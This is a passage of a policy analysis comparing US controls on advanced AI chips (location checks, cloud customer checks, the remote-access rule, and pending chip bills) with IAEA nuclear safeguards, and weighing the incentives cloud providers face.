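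The Chip Security Act would also use export licences to put pressure on the seller, which none of the nuclear rules does. That pressure works only while Washington wants to restrict sales. Before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had warned in Transformer that location checks make sense only if the government cares about limiting China's access. A chipmaker that expects the policy to loosen has less reason to invest in location checks, much as an American reactor vendor has less reason to invest in safeguards if it expects the IAEA never to select its plant.

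The government demanding the check is the seller's own, so a Malaysian data-centre owner would answer to both a foreign government and a foreign supplier, with no equivalent of a safeguards agreement to limit what they could ask for. Distrust is therefore a more serious objection for chips than for reactors, where most customers' governments have already accepted inspection by treaty.

No agency like the IAEA exists to follow up on a suspicious reading. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add only about ten people. The seller would do much of the checking, using its own software to take readings on the customer's machines. The IAEA is wary of joint-use equipment because it creates this kind of dependence.

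The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports testimony in which Huang described the limits of private inspection. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to after some of its shipment inspections were blocked. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but that did not give its inspectors access to the chips it had already delivered. By contrast, when a state obstructs IAEA inspectors, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council.

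## Cloud providers and checks on customers and chips

Nvidia's new tracking requirement applies to cloud providers, the chip trade's closest equivalent to nuclear plant operators. A provider owns the equipment, runs it day and night and holds its customers' confidential data. Any auditor or location check has to work inside its buildings.

The comparison fails on one important point, because companies can use chips remotely. If inspectors find every fuel assembly in a reactor's storage pond, they know that nobody has diverted one. But if an auditor finds every chip in a Malaysian data centre, a Chinese company could still be using all of them over the internet, and a location check would correctly place them in Malaysia. Governments therefore want providers to check their customers as well as their chips.

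National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this rental trade grew. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting the chips to such an entity counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* (2026), the US government has alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia.

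### The know-your-customer proposal of 2024

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to establish who its customers are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one for American cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers of their services do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

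The Commerce Department's proposal was mainly about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up, so it covered much more than AI chips. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it extended to proxy services and domain name resolution, and compare its checks with those in the financial industry.

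The department took comments until 29 April 2024, but the proposal appears never to have become a final rule. It was based on a 2021 presidential order about cyberattacks and a 2023 order about AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the AI reporting requirement.

### Renting chips that a customer may not buy

The Remote Access Security Act would treat renting controlled chips much like exporting them, allowing the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to pass the bill so that the department could fully enforce its export controls. IAPS's *Remote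 Access Security Act (RASA)* also supports the bill but criticises the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

The Senate had not passed it by early December 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it, along with other chip bills, to the annual defence bill. Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026).

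Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department brought an interim final rule into force on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

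"Large" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, counted at one site or across data centres that share their work. A customer might stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers, but would struggle to train one large model across both.

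The rule affects cloud providers through their chip suppliers. Exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their ownership. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre withholds this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A reactor operator can often wait until shortly before start-up to submit its design information, whereas a provider that won't answer questions may not get its chips. Even after delivery, a provider needs a licence to start serving restricted customers above the threshold.

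The rule controls shipments to data centres abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer.

Its legal basis is also disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and had backed the Remote Access Security Act as if it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Reactor vendors complain that the IAEA settles its requirements late, but cloud providers that relied on the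 Bureau's earlier advice have a worse problem, because the Bureau now says they were breaking the law. Providers already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. TechRadar reports that Nvidia supports a law that would formally authorise the new restrictions.

### What providers object to

The fullest published objections come from 21 comments that the Commerce Department received on a 2021 notice, before it added the AI reporting duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised them in its 2024 proposal but did not say which came from cloud providers.

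Most commenters wanted the department to weigh costs against benefits and worried that compliance would be expensive. The department accepted that some providers would face new costs. In response, it adjusted the requirements to a provider's size and risk and offered exemptions to providers with good security practices against abuse. When it announced the proposal, it also noted that other industries already had similar rules.

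Cost was a stronger objection to the 2024 proposal than it is to the November rule. Checking a foreign customer who spends $20 a month could easily cost more than the provider earns from the account. The November threshold applies to much larger customers. At a hypothetical rate of $2 an hour for each H100, a customer renting 760 of them all year would pay about $13.3 million. A $50,000 investigation of that customer's ownership would cost less than 0.4% of the rent. The cost rises when the customer is an intermediary. The rule also covers computing that reaches a restricted company indirectly, so the provider has to investigate the intermediary's customers too.

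Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because capable attackers know how to evade them. This is a good reason not to rely on a passport scan or a company registration, which a shell company can supply. The argument is weaker for a customer spending millions a year, whose payments are harder to disguise.

Others asked the department to respect European and Californian privacy law. The department answered that the law either did not protect the information the department wanted or allowed exceptions for collecting it. That answer may be enough for names and addresses. Reporting what a customer trains is more intrusive, and a provider that promises confidentiality may not know what its customers are training.

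Commenters also warned that foreign customers might move to foreign providers if the department could order American companies to restrict those customers' accounts. The department replied only that it had tried to minimise the cost to American business. The November rule addresses this concern better because it applies equally to a Malaysian provider that uses American chips, though a customer could still move to a provider with Chinese chips. Nvidia, whose sales depend on cloud providers, said in July that the remote-access proposal could have "a material impact on our business", The Standard reports.

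### Letting American owners certify their own chips

American providers could get an easier version of the location check. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would let a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, as an alternative to methods such as audits and timed replies. The Commerce Department would first have to determine that the company kept continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips.

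This would suit a large provider that already keeps track of its chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports, citing two sources, that Google tracks its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security reasons. Google did not respond to Reuters, so the extent and accuracy of its tracking are unknown. If the report is right, certification would mostly mean turning existing records into a statement.

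The weakness is that the owner would be vouching for itself, which the IAEA does not accept from a plant operator. The draft partly deals with this by allowing but not requiring the Commerce Department to check a chip's location and ownership itself. A certificate also shows only that the chips are still there, not who is renting them.

According to accounts of its later text, the bill, which is not yet law, keeps company attestations as an option. The November rule gives American companies a related advantage. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if reports are filed. Katten says the recipients file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says whoever ships or transfers the chips must report. The exemption does not cover the remote-access rule, so an American provider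 in Malaysia still has to know who its large customers are.

### How far self-interest goes

A provider has good commercial reasons to collect some of the information that governments want.

| What a government wants to know | Provider's own reason to find out |
|---|---|
| Whether the chips are still in the building | Strong, because they are valuable and thieves could take them |
| Who pays the bill | Strong |
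| Who ultimately owns the customer | Weak, unless a supplier or regulator asks |
| What the customer uses the chips for | Weak, and customers may object |
| Whether the provider is itself diverting chips | None |

Commenters told the Commerce Department that cloud providers did not all collect the same customer data, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Those details are not enough to discover that a customer has a Chinese parent company.

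Google's reported tracking of its chips guards against outsiders, as fences do at a reactor. Export officials also have to consider that the owner of the chips may be smuggling them.

Even a provider that means to obey the law may prefer not to ask who owns a customer. The check is cheap, but a bad answer means losing the customer. Suppose the customer paying $13.3 million a year brings in a profit of $4 million, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a prohibited rental. The expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the penalty is more than $40 million. Early planning for a camera mount saves a reactor project money, but a customer check can lose a provider money if it uncovers a prohibited customer.

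Chip supply changes this calculation. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. By itself, that limit is far looser than the government's. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, but a single customer renting all 4,900 would have more than six times the official threshold. Nvidia has also said it will implement the November rule. According to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware, providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

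### What pushed firms in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined American security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care to find lessons for securing AI developers. Government agencies and industry bodies had set up these rules because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The nuclear case covers the safety and security of power plants, not IAEA inspection.

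Some regimes followed repeated failures, such as blackouts and the theft of health records. Others aimed to prevent disasters that would mostly harm people outside the company. The chemical rules, for example, aimed to protect the more than 89 million Americans who live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. For government contractors, the main incentive was access to contracts or data.

In the electricity industry, voluntary standards fell short. After a 1965 blackout that affected more than 30 million people, utilities created a body to promote reliability. It could not compel them to follow its standards, and some did not. The body itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

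Utilities had a reason to want rules for one another, because one careless company could cut off its neighbours' power. A cloud provider that refuses a Chinese customer suffers no such harm when a rival accepts the business, and mainly loses the sale. Providers are therefore less likely to organise effective checks among themselves. They are more like the chemical companies, where the harm fell on others and the government imposed the rules. A common rule would also assure careful providers that their competitors face the same costs. The supply of chips could be used to enforce it, as contracts are for government suppliers.

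Making checks mandatory did not guarantee that they were good. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators for American health-privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints rose. The government's approval scheme for its own cloud suppliers became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. The legal authority for the chemical rules expired in 2023. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies received certificates they should not have had. Any scheme in which chip owners certify themselves could have the same problem.

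Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produced the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the companies protected themselves. Their cases are better evidence of why governments stepped in than of how much the rules achieved.
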